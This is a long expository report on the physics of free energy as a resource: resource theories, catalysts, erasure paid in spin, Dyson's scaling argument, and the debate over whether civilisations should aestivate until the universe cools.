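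Ideal repairs would take little free energy. Each atom in a kilogram of iron moves about once in 10⁶⁵ years, and there are about 10²⁵ atoms, so one of them moves about every 10⁴⁰ years. If the syndrome for each move (the information that identifies the error) has 100 bits of entropy, putting every atom back over 10⁶⁵ years takes about 29 kJ at 3 K, less than the food energy in two grams of sugar. However, the atoms of the repair machine would also move, so it would need repairs too.

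Matter may not last that long. Experiments show only that protons survive for at least about 10³⁴ years on average, and some theories predict that they decay. In *An upper limit to the lifetime of stellar remnants from gravitational pair production* (2024), Falcke, Wondrak and van Suijlekom argue that even if protons are stable, all massive objects slowly evaporate by a process like the one Stephen Hawking proposed for black holes. They estimate that a neutron star would last about 10⁶⁸ years, and their formula gives about 10⁸⁹ years for something as dense as rock. Nobody has observed this process. If matter disappears in either way, rearranging the remaining atoms can't replace it, and making a new kilogram from energy alone would take at least 9 × 10¹⁶ J.

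## Is one number enough to price a physical state?

A currency needs one price for each thing. If free energy works like a currency, a system's free energy should determine what an agent can turn the system into, and the work needed to make something should exactly equal the work the agent can later extract from it. Both conditions hold to an excellent approximation for a litre of gas, but neither generally holds for a single atom or a single unreliable bit. An agent can also make some changes, including erasure, by using up something other than energy.

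### What an agent can have for nothing

Physicists study the value of physical states with resource theories, an approach they first developed for quantum entanglement. A resource theory specifies which states and operations an agent can use freely, and treats everything else as a resource. *An introductory review of the resource theory approach to thermodynamics* (Lostaglio, 2018) compares this to travel. Fuel and bus tickets are resources for most people, but someone who could teleport anywhere would have no use for them.

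The thermodynamic theory has two rules ("free" here means costless, unlike in "free energy").

- Free states: the agent can have any amount of matter in equilibrium with a heat bath at temperature T.
- Free operations: the agent can make systems interact with one another and with the bath in any way that conserves total energy exactly, and can throw away any part afterwards.

No other state could be free, because an agent with an unlimited supply of it could extract work from enough copies. The rules otherwise give the agent unlimited skill, even control over every molecule in the bath, so they describe the limits of any possible technology that uses one bath. Any work the agent uses has to come from a battery included in the calculation. The simplest battery is a work bit, which has two energy levels and stores work W in the upper one.

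The central problem is determining which states an agent can turn into which others. Under the ordinary second law, a large system at fixed temperature and volume can change from one state to another exactly when its free energy doesn't increase.

### A change that ordinary free energy fails to rule out

Suppose a system has two energy levels kT ln 2 apart. In equilibrium the upper level is half as likely as the lower one, so the system spends two-thirds of its time in the lower level and one-third in the upper. An agent has one of these systems in its lower level and wants to give it a 70 per cent probability of being in the upper level.

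If energy is counted from the lower level, the system starts with no energy, no entropy and therefore a free energy of zero. The target state has an average energy of 0.49 kT and an entropy of 0.61 k, so its free energy is −0.13 kT. Free energy would fall, and the bath could supply the 0.49 kT as heat.

Yet the agent can't make this change. A free operation must leave a system in equilibrium if it starts there, since otherwise the agent could make a resource out of nothing. A system in equilibrium is in its lower level two-thirds of the time. If the operation raised it in 70 per cent of those cases, the system would end in the upper level at least 47 per cent of the time, instead of 33 per cent. By the same reasoning, the agent can raise a system from the lower level to the upper one with a probability of at most 50 per cent.

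Brandão, Horodecki and colleagues (2013), in *The second laws of quantum thermodynamics*, found the full set of conditions for systems without quantum superpositions of different energies. Let pᵢ be the probability that the system is in level i, and qᵢ the probability in equilibrium. For every number α from zero upwards, they define a free energy

F(α) = kT/(α − 1) × ln(Σ pᵢ^α qᵢ^(1−α)) − kT ln Z,

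where Z is a constant for a given system and temperature. As α approaches 1, the formula turns into the ordinary free energy, U − TS. A change is possible only if none of these free energies increases. If none does, the agent can make the change as accurately as it likes, although it may need a catalyst.

Each value of α weights likely and unlikely levels differently. F(0) depends only on which levels are certain to be empty, while F(∞) depends only on the largest ratio of a level's probability to its equilibrium probability. In the example, this ratio starts at 1 ÷ (2/3) = 1.5, for the lower level, and would end at 0.7 ÷ (1/3) = 2.1, for the upper one. F(∞) would therefore rise by kT ln(2.1/1.5), or about 0.34 kT, even though the ordinary free energy falls.

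### How a catalyst helps

In this theory, a catalyst is a system that makes a change possible and returns to its initial state. Brandão and colleagues illustrate this with an example from research on entanglement. A system has four levels of equal energy, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. The agent wants to change these probabilities to 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1.

When all levels have the same energy, free operations amount to random shuffling, which can't increase the total probability of the k most likely levels, for any k. The two most likely levels start with a total of 0.75 and would need to reach 0.8, so the agent can't make the change directly.

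Now the agent adds a catalyst with two levels, whose probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The combined system has eight levels. The two most likely now start with a total probability of 0.5, and the target requires only 0.48. The top three start with 0.65 and the target requires 0.64. The top four start with exactly the required 0.8, and the remaining totals are also high enough. The agent can therefore shuffle the eight levels so that the system reaches its target and the catalyst returns to probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

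The catalyst has to return almost exactly to its original state. Brandão and colleagues found that if a fixed error is allowed, however small, every change becomes possible, including pumping heat from a cold bath to a hot one. This is because a large enough catalyst can supply the necessary work while its state hardly changes, which physicists call embezzling. If the allowed error must shrink in proportion to the number of particles in the catalyst, only the ordinary second law still applies. The whole family of laws applies if a small amount of work is always enough to repair the catalyst.

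### Making a state can take more work than it returns

Two members of the family correspond directly to amounts of work. Horodecki and Oppenheim (2011), in *Fundamental limitations for quantum and nanoscale thermodynamics*, showed that F(0) determines how much work an agent can be certain of extracting from a small system, and F(∞) determines how much work the agent needs to create the system's state from equilibrium. The ordinary free energy lies between F(0) and F(∞).

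For a bit that is 0 nine times out of ten, the work an agent can extract on average, the work it can be certain of extracting, and the work needed to create the bit are all different. The bit's ordinary free energy is 0.37 kT above that of a random bit, and an agent can extract this much on average, as the Szilard engine with an unreliable measurement did. The agent can't be certain of extracting any work. The bit may be either 0 or 1, so a process that always yielded work from it would also yield work from a completely random bit, which the second law forbids. Creating the bit takes kT ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59 kT.

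The bit's value also depends on how much risk the agent accepts. If the agent can tolerate a 10 per cent chance of failure, it can treat the bit as a 0 and try for the full kT ln 2, or 0.69 kT. A perfectly blank bit has the same value, kT ln 2, under every member of the family, so an agent can in principle make one and use it up again without loss.

Horodecki and Oppenheim found that the gap between the two prices closes for large numbers of particles, because random variations average out. The standard formula for such variations shows how quickly. Suppose an agent makes or uses many independent bits of this kind at once and accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure. With a hundred bits, the gap is about as large as the average value of the whole batch. With a million bits it is about 1 per cent of that value, and with a terabyte about four parts in a million.

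Even a large system can need more than one number. Imagine a sealed one-terabyte drive that is equally likely to be blank or full of random data. Its average value is about half that of a blank drive, but nobody can be sure of getting any work from it, and making one requires having almost as much work available as making a blank drive. The bits all depend on the same coin toss, so their variations don't average out. Brandão and colleagues note that large systems can have the same problem if their particles interact over long distances.

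### One price again, with a little correlation

One number can also be enough for a single small system if the agent may use a catalyst under looser rules. Müller (2017), in *Correlating thermal machines and the second law at the nanoscale*, still required the catalyst to return to exactly its initial state, but let it end up correlated with the system it had acted on. The agent can then reuse the catalyst on fresh systems, though not on the same one.

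In Müller's example, the agent wants to take the two-level system described above out of equilibrium and make both levels equally likely. This raises the ordinary free energy by 0.06 kT, but with an uncorrelated catalyst of any size the agent needs 0.41 kT of work, nearly seven times as much.

A correlated catalyst with only two states reduces the work to about 0.26 kT. The catalyst has a 70 per cent chance of being in state 1 both before and after, but afterwards its state is correlated with the system's. The system is in its lower level 57 per cent of the time when the catalyst is in state 1 and 33 per cent when it is in state 0. Larger catalysts can bring the work as close to 0.06 kT as the agent wants, but never below it.

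Müller proved that this holds in general. For states without superpositions of different energies, an agent with a suitable catalyst can make a change as accurately as it likes if and only if the ordinary free energy doesn't increase. The correlation can be as weak as the agent chooses, though not zero. The other members of the family no longer matter, because the free energies of two correlated systems don't simply add up. For example, F(∞) can rise for the system alone without rising for the system and catalyst together.

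The theorem doesn't provide a practical machine, because each change needs its own catalyst, which may be enormous. One of Müller's examples uses a catalyst with about 10³⁰ levels. The result is also weaker for extracting work than for using it. To extract a definite amount of work every time, the agent needs an additional system to absorb some entropy. Each use slightly damages that system, so the method fails after enough cycles. Müller left open whether a better method could avoid this.

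### Superpositions and correlations

A quantum system can also be in a superposition of different energies. This property, called coherence, makes it harder to value a state with one number. For example, when the two-level system is in a superposition that gives the upper level a one-third probability, it has no entropy, and the ordinary formula puts its free energy 0.64 kT above equilibrium. But Horodecki and Oppenheim showed that an agent can't extract any work from a single system in this state using free operations, under which it behaves as if it were in equilibrium.

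Free operations can't create coherence, even with a correlated catalyst. For years this seemed to rule out a single second law for quantum states, unless the agent received some coherence from outside. *Recovery of the second law in fully quantum thermodynamics* (Shiraishi and Takagi, 2025) proved that the agent needs no outside coherence if the starting state already has the right kinds. With a correlated catalyst, the agent can then turn that state into another, as accurately as it likes, exactly when the free energy doesn't increase.

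The condition is that if the target state has coherence between two energy levels, the gap between them must be a sum or difference of gaps across which the starting state has coherence. For instance, a state with coherence across gaps of 1 and √2 units can supply coherence across a gap of 1 + √2. Even a trace of coherence across the starting gaps is enough. Almost every quantum state meets the condition, but a state with no coherence can never produce any.

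These theorems let the agent choose its catalyst. For a particular small device, Günhan, Pusuluk and colleagues (2026), in *Catalytic quantum thermodynamics beyond additivity and reduced-state monotones*, show that free energies calculated separately for the system and the catalyst don't determine which transformations are possible. They considered a two-level system with a two-level catalyst, fixed the final state of each, and varied only the correlation between them. Free operations could produce a weak classical correlation but not a stronger one. They also couldn't produce a quantum correlation with the same mutual information as the permitted classical one, so the kind of correlation mattered as well as the amount. This is compatible with Müller's theorem, because the agent can choose a catalyst and a correlation that work.

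The laws also assume a perfectly uniform bath. *Violation of all the second laws of thermal operations by inhomogeneous reservoirs* (Shu, Cai and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple model in which a system collides with bath particles whose energy gaps vary slightly. However small the variation, some starting states break every law in the family except the one for α = 0. The system settles into an equilibrium slightly different from the one used to calculate its free energy, so its free energy falls to a minimum and then rises a little. Because the rise shrinks as the bath becomes more uniform, the result is a reason to treat the laws as close approximations in practice, but it does not offer a way to get free work.

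### Erasing a bit without using energy

So far every price has been in units of energy. But energy is only one of several conserved quantities. In *Information erasure without an energy cost*, Vaccaro and Barnett (2010) described how to erase a bit using angular momentum instead. Their memory is a particle with spin, a built-in angular momentum that can point up or down. The two directions differ by one unit of angular momentum, ħ, and have the same energy if there is no magnetic field.

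The agent needs a large reservoir of similar spins, most of which point down. Suppose 10 per cent point up. The memory starts in a random direction, and the agent wants it to point down, which stands for 0.

1. The memory and the reservoir exchange spin at random until they reach equilibrium. The memory now points up only 10 per cent of the time.
2. The agent adds a fresh spin that points down, and flips it if the memory points up. The two spins now always agree, and "both up" has two more units of angular momentum than "both down".
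3. The pair exchanges spin with the reservoir two units at a time. The reservoir seldom gives up two units at once, so in equilibrium the pair is up only 1.2 per cent of the time.
4. The agent adds more spins in the same way. With three, the chance that they all point up is 0.14 per cent, and it keeps falling.

Eventually all these spins almost certainly point down, and the agent has erased the bit. In this example the reservoir gains no energy, but it gains 0.61ħ of angular momentum, partly from the memory and partly from the agent's flips.

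A real device would probably use some energy. Stray magnetic fields would give the two directions slightly different energies, and the agent would have to finish before the spins exchanged much energy with their surroundings. Vaccaro and Barnett accept that a large reservoir would take significant effort to build. They claim only that the laws of physics don't set a minimum energy for erasure when another kind of reservoir is available. *Beyond Landauer erasure* (2013) suggests thinking of what erasure uses up in terms of whichever quantity distinguishes a 0 from a 1.

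The agent does use up order in the reservoir. A spin that points up 10 per cent of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so it can absorb 0.53 bits before it becomes completely random. Erasing one random bit therefore uses up the order in at least 1.9 such spins. In *Memory erasure with finite-sized spin reservoir*, Croucher and Vaccaro (2021) calculated that a finite reservoir erases less information than an infinite one, and studied how its performance declines with repeated use.

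Maxwell's demon could therefore erase its memory with the spin reservoir and keep all the work it gains from the heat bath. Kelvin's version of the second law still holds, because the spins have changed as well as the heat bath. They are more random than before, and total entropy hasn't fallen.

### Exchange rates between energy and spin

An agent can also pay for an erasure partly in energy and partly in spin. Lostaglio, Jennings and Rudolph (2015), in *Thermodynamic resource theories, non-commutativity and maximum entropy principles*, proved that the total must satisfy

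energy/kT + γ × spin ≥ ln 2

for each random bit. Here "energy" and "spin" are the amounts that go into the heat bath and the spin reservoir, and γ measures how ordered the reservoir is. If a fraction f of its spins point up, γ is ln((1 − f)/f)/ħ. Paying only in energy gives the Landauer limit. Paying only in spin takes at least 0.32ħ when f is 10 per cent. Vaccaro and Barnett's method used about twice that in the example because it changes the spin in whole units of ħ.

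To erase the bit using both energy and spin, the agent slowly raises the energy of the state that represents 1 while the memory is in contact with the heat bath, which makes that state less likely. It then transfers the partly erased bit from energy levels to spin and finishes erasing it with the spin reservoir. If the agent makes the transfer when the energy gap reaches 2 kT, the erasure takes 0.33 kT of energy and at least 0.17ħ of spin.

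The exchange rate depends on the two reservoirs. One ħ can replace 2.2 kT of energy when 10 per cent of the spins point up, and 4.6 kT when 1 per cent do. If half point up, γ is zero and the spin reservoir can't replace any energy. Temperature matters in the same way for energy, since a joule delivered to a colder bath can carry away more entropy.

Lostaglio and colleagues quote the physicist Herbert Callen's view that energy's special place in thermodynamics is "purely conventional". In practice, though, energy has an advantage because heat baths are much more common than large reservoirs of ordered spins. An agent with only a battery and a heat bath must align its own spins, which takes at least kT ln 2 of work per bit of order, so the spins only store free energy that the agent has already used to align them.

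Negentropy is nevertheless the more general name for the resource, because it doesn't depend on which conserved quantity carries the entropy away. *Resource theory of quantum thermodynamics* (Ng and Woods, 2018) describes a simpler theory in which all states have the same energy. The only free states are completely random ones, and the resource is purity, which for a memory is the same as its negentropy. Even in this theory, a single small system needs a family of entropies to describe it, so one number isn't enough even when the resource is counted in bits instead of joules. One number is enough only if there is a correlated catalyst or the system has many nearly independent parts, as most fuel tanks, batteries and computer memories do.

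## Does free energy buy more if it is spent later?

A joule of free energy can erase more bits in the far future if the waste heat has to go into the cosmic background, because the background is getting colder. An agent gets no such benefit from saving negentropy that it can use without involving the background. Physicists first studied the question to find out whether life could last forever, and later because the answer might explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens.

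The cosmic background is faint radiation left over from the Big Bang that fills space at a temperature of about 3 K. Expanding space stretches the radiation and cools it in proportion, so its temperature will halve when distances between galaxies double. At 3 K, one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²² bits, a hundred times as many as at 300 K.

### Dyson's plan for living forever

Dyson (1979), in *Time Without End*, asked whether life could go on forever with a finite store of energy. He assumed that any living thing could have a colder copy, with every energy in its structure scaled down by the same factor as the temperature around it. The copy would have the same experiences, slowed by the same factor. He called this the biological scaling hypothesis and accepted that no experiment could test it.

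On this hypothesis, a moment of experience produces the same entropy at any temperature, so the energy it uses is proportional to temperature. A person gives off about 200 watts at 300 K. If a moment of consciousness lasts a second, as Dyson supposed, it uses about 200 J. A copy of the person at 3 K would take 100 seconds to experience the same moment and would use about 2 J.

Cooling down isn't enough, because the copy also has to get rid of its heat. The heat it produces per second falls as the square of its temperature, but the most it can radiate falls as the cube, so below some temperature it would overheat. Dyson's solution was for life to hibernate, sleeping part of the time while its radiators keep shedding heat.

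In Dyson's example, the temperature of life and the fraction of time it spends awake both fall as t^(−3/8), where t is the age of the universe. When the universe is 10,000 times its present age, life runs at 9.5 K, is awake 3 per cent of the time, and its average power has fallen by a factor of about 30,000. The total amount of experience grows without limit, as t^(1/4), but power falls as t^(−9/8), fast enough for the total energy used to stay finite. For a society as complex as present-day humanity, Dyson put the total energy at 6 × 10³⁰ J, which the Sun radiates in a few hours.

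### A final temperature

Dyson assumed that the expansion of the universe was slowing down. Observations in the late 1990s indicated that it is speeding up, which physicists attribute to dark energy. If dark energy stays constant, every observer eventually has a horizon at a fixed distance, and nothing beyond it can ever reach them. Physicists predict that such a horizon gives off faint radiation, as a black hole does, at a temperature that never falls. Sandberg and colleagues put this temperature at 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K.

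Krauss and Starkman argue in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that this temperature makes Dyson's plan fail. Life can't run colder than its surroundings without a refrigerator, which uses energy, so each moment of experience needs a minimum amount of energy and a finite supply allows only a finite number of moments. By Dyson's formula, 6 × 10³⁰ J would be enough for about 10⁵⁰ moments at the final temperature. The horizon's radiation can't supply more energy, because cooling a body below that temperature takes more free energy than the body yields as it warms up.

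Krauss and Starkman also thought the plan would fail in any other expanding universe, for three reasons. Hibernators need an alarm clock, which uses some power and will eventually break while nobody is awake to repair it. A civilisation can gather only a finite amount of matter, so its memory is finite and it must erase old records to make room for new ones. A finite system also has a lowest energy state, with a gap between that state and the next. Once the thermal energy of its surroundings is much smaller than this gap, the system can no longer exchange energy with them and stops computing.

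*Is Life Analog or Digital?* (Dyson, 2001) conceded the last point for life that stores information in discrete states, but not for analog life, which uses continuous quantities. Dyson imagined a living cloud of dust grains that expands as it cools. The number of states open to each grain grows with the size of the cloud, so no fixed energy gap stops the cloud. This answers the argument about energy gaps, but the cloud would still have to shed its heat into surroundings that never get colder than the horizon.

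Whether there is a final temperature depends on dark energy. Freese and Kinney, in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, considered universes in which dark energy slowly thins out as space expands. In their simplest case, the horizon's temperature falls in proportion to 1/t, faster than Dyson's schedule requires, and life could continue indefinitely, though it could keep only a finite number of memories.

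### The aestivation hypothesis

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković argued in 2017 that a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible should wait before using its energy. Erasing a bit takes at least kT ln 2 of work, where T is the temperature of the surroundings, and T will fall from about 3 K by a factor of about 10³⁰ before it reaches its final value. They estimated that this will take 1.4 trillion years, although their formula and the present expansion rate give closer to one trillion. Each joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. By this reasoning, converting the mass of the Earth to energy at the end of the wait would allow more computation than converting the whole observable universe today.

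They offered this as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found evidence of aliens in a universe old enough to have produced many civilisations. Perhaps the aliens are aestivating, as some animals do when they sleep through a hot summer. The hypothesis rests on six assumptions.

1. Some civilisations mature much earlier than humanity.
2. They can expand over large volumes of space and gain power over what is there.
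3. They have solved their coordination problems, so that no faction starts early.
4. A civilisation can keep control of its volume against others.
5. At least some mature civilisations aestivate.
6. Aestivation is largely invisible.

Sandberg and colleagues argue that waiting would help even a reversible computer. The Landauer limit applies only to erasing information, which reversible computing mostly avoids, but the computer must still erase some bits to prepare blank memory and correct errors, and each erasure takes less energy in a colder universe.

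The paper's own figures suggest a much smaller gain than 10³⁰ in practice, because a working civilisation heats itself. If it were as large as a supercluster of galaxies, with a radius of 50 megaparsecs (about 160 million light years), using just one watt in total would keep it at 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ K, far above the final temperature. Spending the same energy more slowly would keep it colder, and the total number of erasures would then grow as the fourth root of the time taken. Close to 10⁻³⁰ K, the heat from a single erasure would take about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away. The version the paper calls more realistic runs at 10⁻⁸ K on 10¹⁰ watts, about the output of a large power station. The cosmic background will be that cold in about 270 billion years. A joule used at that temperature erases 300 million times as many bits as at 3 K, which is still a strong reason to wait if the argument is otherwise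 correct.

### One bit for one bit, at any temperature

Bennett and colleagues argue that it isn't. They built a model in which waiting does pay, to show what the argument has to assume. It has four parts:

- a memory that gradually fills with random bits as the civilisation corrects errors;
- a store of energy that can do a great deal of work but can hardly absorb any entropy;
- a heat bath, standing for the cosmic background, that gets colder over time;
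- a machine that uses work from the store to move entropy from the memory into the bath.

Erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat into the surrounding heat bath, where T is the bath's temperature, because the entropy has nowhere else to go. A civilisation can therefore erase more bits with the same store of free energy if it waits for T to fall.

The store is unrealistic because real matter can absorb entropy as well as supply energy, and the present universe is full of matter far from equilibrium. A civilisation can run an engine between a hot body and a cooler one, use the work to erase its memory, and put the entropy into the cooler body. The number of bits it can erase this way equals the pair's negentropy in bits. The background temperature doesn't matter, because no heat goes there. Bennett and colleagues trace the mistake to treating all of a reservoir's energy as free energy.

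The two metal blocks from the start of the report, at 400 K and 300 K, show why using free energy early doesn't reduce the total number of bits a civilisation can erase. It can use the blocks to erase 2.2 × 10²⁴ bits today, which leaves both at 350 K. They still hold all their heat, so in the far future the civilisation can run an engine between them and the background. If it had left the blocks alone until then, it could have erased about 2.7 × 10⁵⁸ bits. Now it can erase exactly 2.2 × 10²⁴ fewer, the number it has already erased. Robin Hanson writes in his post about the reply, *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, that a civilisation can use the negentropy it has "without any penalty for early withdrawal".

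But by these figures, the later harvest is vastly larger. So although the reply removes the reason to stay idle now, there is still reason to save heat for a colder universe.

### When waiting does pay

Bennett and colleagues agree that waiting pays once two conditions hold.

- The civilisation controls all the matter it can reach, and can stop every process there that wastes negentropy, including leaks of heat into the background.
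- It has used up all the differences within that matter, which has settled to a single temperature.

After that, the only resource left is the difference between the matter and the background. Suppose a reservoir has a constant heat capacity C, and R is its temperature divided by the temperature T of the bath. As it cools, an ideal engine turns a fraction of its heat into work, and that fraction shrinks to zero as the reservoir approaches T. Adding up the work gives CT(R − 1 − ln R). Dividing by kT ln 2 gives the number of erasures:

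N = (C/(k ln 2)) × (R − 1 − ln R).

For a block at 300 K with a heat capacity of 1,000 J/K, N is about 10²⁸ when the background is at 3 K and about 10⁵⁸ when the background reaches its final temperature. When R is large, N is almost proportional to 1/T, as the aestivation hypothesis requires.

An impatient owner loses nearly all of this. Using the block now erases 10²⁸ bits and cools it to 3 K. The owner could then run the engine again each time the background cools by another 1 per cent. Each round erases about 5 × 10²¹ bits, so the roughly 6,900 rounds before the final temperature add less than half a per cent to the first 10²⁸. Smaller steps add even less, because halving the step doubles the number of rounds but quarters the yield of each. If the owner instead stops after the first use and waits with the 3 K block, it can still erase about 10⁵⁶ bits at the end, which is 1 per cent of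 the 10⁵⁸ it could have erased by leaving the block unused until then.

The two cases differ in where the waste heat goes. It remains available if it stays in a closed reservoir, but it is lost for good once released into the 3 K background.

Keeping it closed for a trillion years would be very hard. One of the blocks at 350 K could leak no more than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ watts if it were to keep half its heat for 1.4 trillion years. A bare, black block of aluminium with the same heat capacity radiates nearly 30 watts. Unburnt fuel needs no such insulation, so a civilisation that can't insulate its reservoirs well enough has a practical reason to leave some fuel unused. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't address the limits of insulation. They also warn that a finite region contains only a finite amount of background radiation, which could undermine both their argument and the one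 they criticise.

However, some natural fuel is lost during the wait, because stars are already burning theirs and radiating the heat into a 3 K sky. Sandberg and colleagues answer that a star turns less than a thousandth of its mass into radiation over its lifetime, a small loss to a civilisation that can later convert the rest into energy. If the civilisation can only fuse hydrogen, the stars will radiate away most of the energy it could have used, so staying dormant while they burn would be a serious mistake.

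### Why even inert matter becomes valuable

A cooling background also gives a civilisation a new use for matter that contains no negentropy of its own. In the method Bennett and colleagues describe, the civilisation builds a large, empty container out of inert material and lets background radiation fill it. The civilisation then controls a second reservoir at 3 K. It can run an engine between its warm matter and the container, erase bits, and put the entropy into the trapped radiation. None of this heat escapes, so once the background has cooled further, the civilisation can use the temperature difference between the filled container and the background.

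The container has to be very large, because cold radiation holds little heat. At 3 K, the radiation in a box with sides of about 230 kilometres would have the same heat capacity as one of the metal blocks. Even walls one carbon atom thick would weigh roughly 250 tonnes. A civilisation that wanted to avoid releasing heat could therefore use almost any amount of material. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the falling temperature gives a civilisation one more reason to control everything within its reach, including matter already in equilibrium. However, this matters only if the civilisation wants to perform a very large number of erasures, an aim that doesn't follow from thermodynamics.

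### Starting early and running slowly

The hypothesis covers only erasures, but a computer also loses free energy because it runs at a finite speed. Bennett and colleagues point out that slowing down reduces some of these losses and increases others. If a step takes time t, friction uses negentropy in proportion to 1/t. Errors that occur at a constant rate use it in proportion to t, because more of them happen during a slower step. The total, a/t + bt, is smallest when t = √(a/b). A civilisation short of negentropy would therefore have a best speed, and Hanson argues that it should start as soon as possible and run slowly.

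Cold hardware makes fewer errors, but this isn't necessarily a reason to wait for a colder universe. Sandberg and colleagues wrote that cooling something below its surroundings always dissipates energy. Bennett and colleagues corrected this, explaining that an ideal refrigerator uses work to create a temperature difference, and an engine can recover that work as the cold part warms up.

Hanson adds that aliens would need to stay active enough to notice and resist attacks. In the original hypothesis, automatic systems would guard the territory and stop latecomers from wasting its resources, so a sleeping civilisation would still be doing something, though perhaps very little.

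One reader of Hanson's post also asked whether computation isn't worth more sooner than later. Sandberg and colleagues had argued that a safe civilisation has little reason to discount the future, and that a trillion years of sleep would feel like an instant. That argument works only if nothing the civilisation cares about depends on when it does its computing. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *In physical eschatology is aestivation a sound strategy* suggested that a future AI may need its results early to influence the fate of the universe. Another replied that the computing resources of a single star system are probably enough for that. If so, the civilisation could do its urgent thinking now and save its other resources for later.

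The same participants disagreed about whether the universe might end in a Big Rip, in which growing dark energy tears everything apart. A civilisation expecting one would have to use its energy before then, but Sandberg and colleagues think a Big Rip would probably be far enough away that waiting would still make sense.

### Colder places instead of later times

Another reader of Hanson's post asked about black holes, which are already colder than the background. One with a billion times the Sun's mass is at about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ K, and according to Sandberg and colleagues the background will take 520 billion years to become colder than that. Used as a heat sink today, such a hole could in principle offer more than half of the thirty powers of ten. But by the standard radiation formula, hardware at the hole's own temperature could shed the heat from only about one erasure every two or three months.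 Warmer hardware could work much faster, but the gain would be smaller.

Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, proposes that civilisations would put their computers in the outer regions of planetary systems, which are already cold. Around a star like the Sun, an object 100 times as far out as the Earth settles at about 28 K, and one 550 times as far out at about 12 K. Erasing a bit at 10 K takes a thirtieth of the energy it takes at 300 K. Starlight from the rest of the Galaxy prevents passive cooling below about 3.5 to 4 K, so moving outward can reduce the energy per erasure by at most a factor of about 80. Garrett cites both sides of the aestivation dispute and notes that even sleeping civilisations would need some machinery running now.

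Temperature matters for a civilisation that lives on starlight, even though the reply to the aestivation hypothesis is correct. Such a civilisation receives a constant flow of energy, and trying to save all of it would soon fill its stores. It has to radiate its waste heat into the sky, so a colder radiator lets it erase more bits per joule.

Vakili (2026), in *Landauer erasure and horizon information in an expanding universe*, calculates the Landauer limit from the temperature of the cosmic horizon instead of the cosmic microwave background. In a universe dominated by matter or radiation, this limit falls in proportion to 1/t, and with constant dark energy it levels off. The horizon's temperature is already close to its final value, so the limit is now about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ J per bit. No computer can reach that limit today, because the 3 K background heats it far more than the horizon's radiation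 does. Vakili treats the horizon's temperature as an effective one and doesn't claim that a machine could use the horizon as a heat bath.

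## Which goals need free energy, and what else do they need?

Most goals that involve changing the world require free energy. Some require none, either because they happen without anyone's help or because an agent can achieve them by switching itself off. Nearly every agent still needs free energy to keep its body or hardware working while it senses, remembers and acts. It also needs time, space, suitable matter and knowledge, which free energy can only partly replace.

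### Seven goals

Building a bridge clearly requires free energy. Extracting a kilogram of iron from its oxide takes at least 6.6 million joules, and lifting a thousand-tonne deck by 50 metres takes 490 million. These minimums apply to any builder, so the requirement comes from the goal itself. An ideal builder would lose none of this free energy, because the finished bridge would store it, partly in the raised deck and partly in the iron, which can release it by rusting. But the builder couldn't use it for anything else without taking the bridge down.

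Keeping a rock where it is usually takes no free energy, because friction and gravity hold it in place for years, much as an energy barrier keeps a stored bit from flipping. Its owner may need a fence or a guard if a neighbour might steal it.

Proving a theorem requires very little free energy. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with the company's AI model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians have verified it. At 40 characters a line, it fills about 5.4 billion bits. Blank memory of that size stores 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ J of free energy at 300 K, which is unavailable for other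 uses as long as the memory holds the proof. A reversible computer could in principle search for a proof and clear its intermediate results with very little further loss. Almost all the energy that real provers use is therefore due to how they work and isn't required by the theorem.

Some goals only restrict what the agent itself does. An agent whose sole aim is never to start a fire can succeed by doing nothing, or by ceasing to exist. But an agent that wants to prevent anyone from ever starting a fire may need sensors, guards and spare parts for as long as there is anything to burn. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article on means shared by agents with very different goals, gives a similar example of a machine that wants to keep one button pressed for as long as possible, and so would build a fortress around the button and store energy for repairs.

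Someone who wants a cup of tea to cool can wait. This goal needs free energy because cooling dissipates it, but the hot tea supplies that free energy, so the agent doesn't have to.

An agent that wants the whole universe to reach equilibrium sooner would count dissipation as success, but it would still need a little work to set off larger losses. For example, a spark of about 0.02 millijoules can ignite hydrogen in air, and each kilogram of hydrogen that burns releases about 118 million joules of free energy. The agent would want access to every store of fuel it could find, but it would save fuel only to reach the next store.

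Another agent might want to preserve a reserve of negentropy, such as a sealed tank of hydrogen kept as a monument. It can't treat the hydrogen as a currency for other goals, because using it up would defeat the purpose. If the tank needs guarding, the free energy for that has to come from somewhere else. Arbital similarly notes that people who value a particular oak tree won't cut it down for wood, however useful wood is for other goals.

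These cases weaken the first two steps of the argument that free energy is a universal currency. Step 1 was that an agent pursues any goal by changing a physical state or holding one fixed, but the restriction and the tea are exceptions. Step 2 was that doing either uses up negentropy, but the rock uses up none, and the ideal bridge only ties some up. Both steps are more convincing as claims about agents. A human brain uses about 20 watts whether the person is designing a bridge or waiting for tea, and an agent that wants to be ready to step in if something goes wrong has to stay active the whole time.

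### How fast a joule can compute

A machine's speed depends on how much energy it contains as well as how much it uses up. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, Margolus and Levitin proved that a quantum system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, takes at least h/(4E) to change into a perfectly distinguishable state, where h is Planck's constant (6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds).

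The proof treats the system's state as a combination of parts with definite energies Eₙ and probabilities pₙ. Each part has a phase that turns like a clock hand, Eₙ/h times a second. After a time t, the overlap between the new state and the old one is

S = Σ pₙ e^(−2πiEₙt/h),

and the two states are perfectly distinguishable when S is zero. For every x from zero upwards, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Using this for each part, with x = 2πEₙt/h, and adding up gives

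Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S.

When S is zero, its real and imaginary parts are both zero, so 4Et/h must be at least 1.

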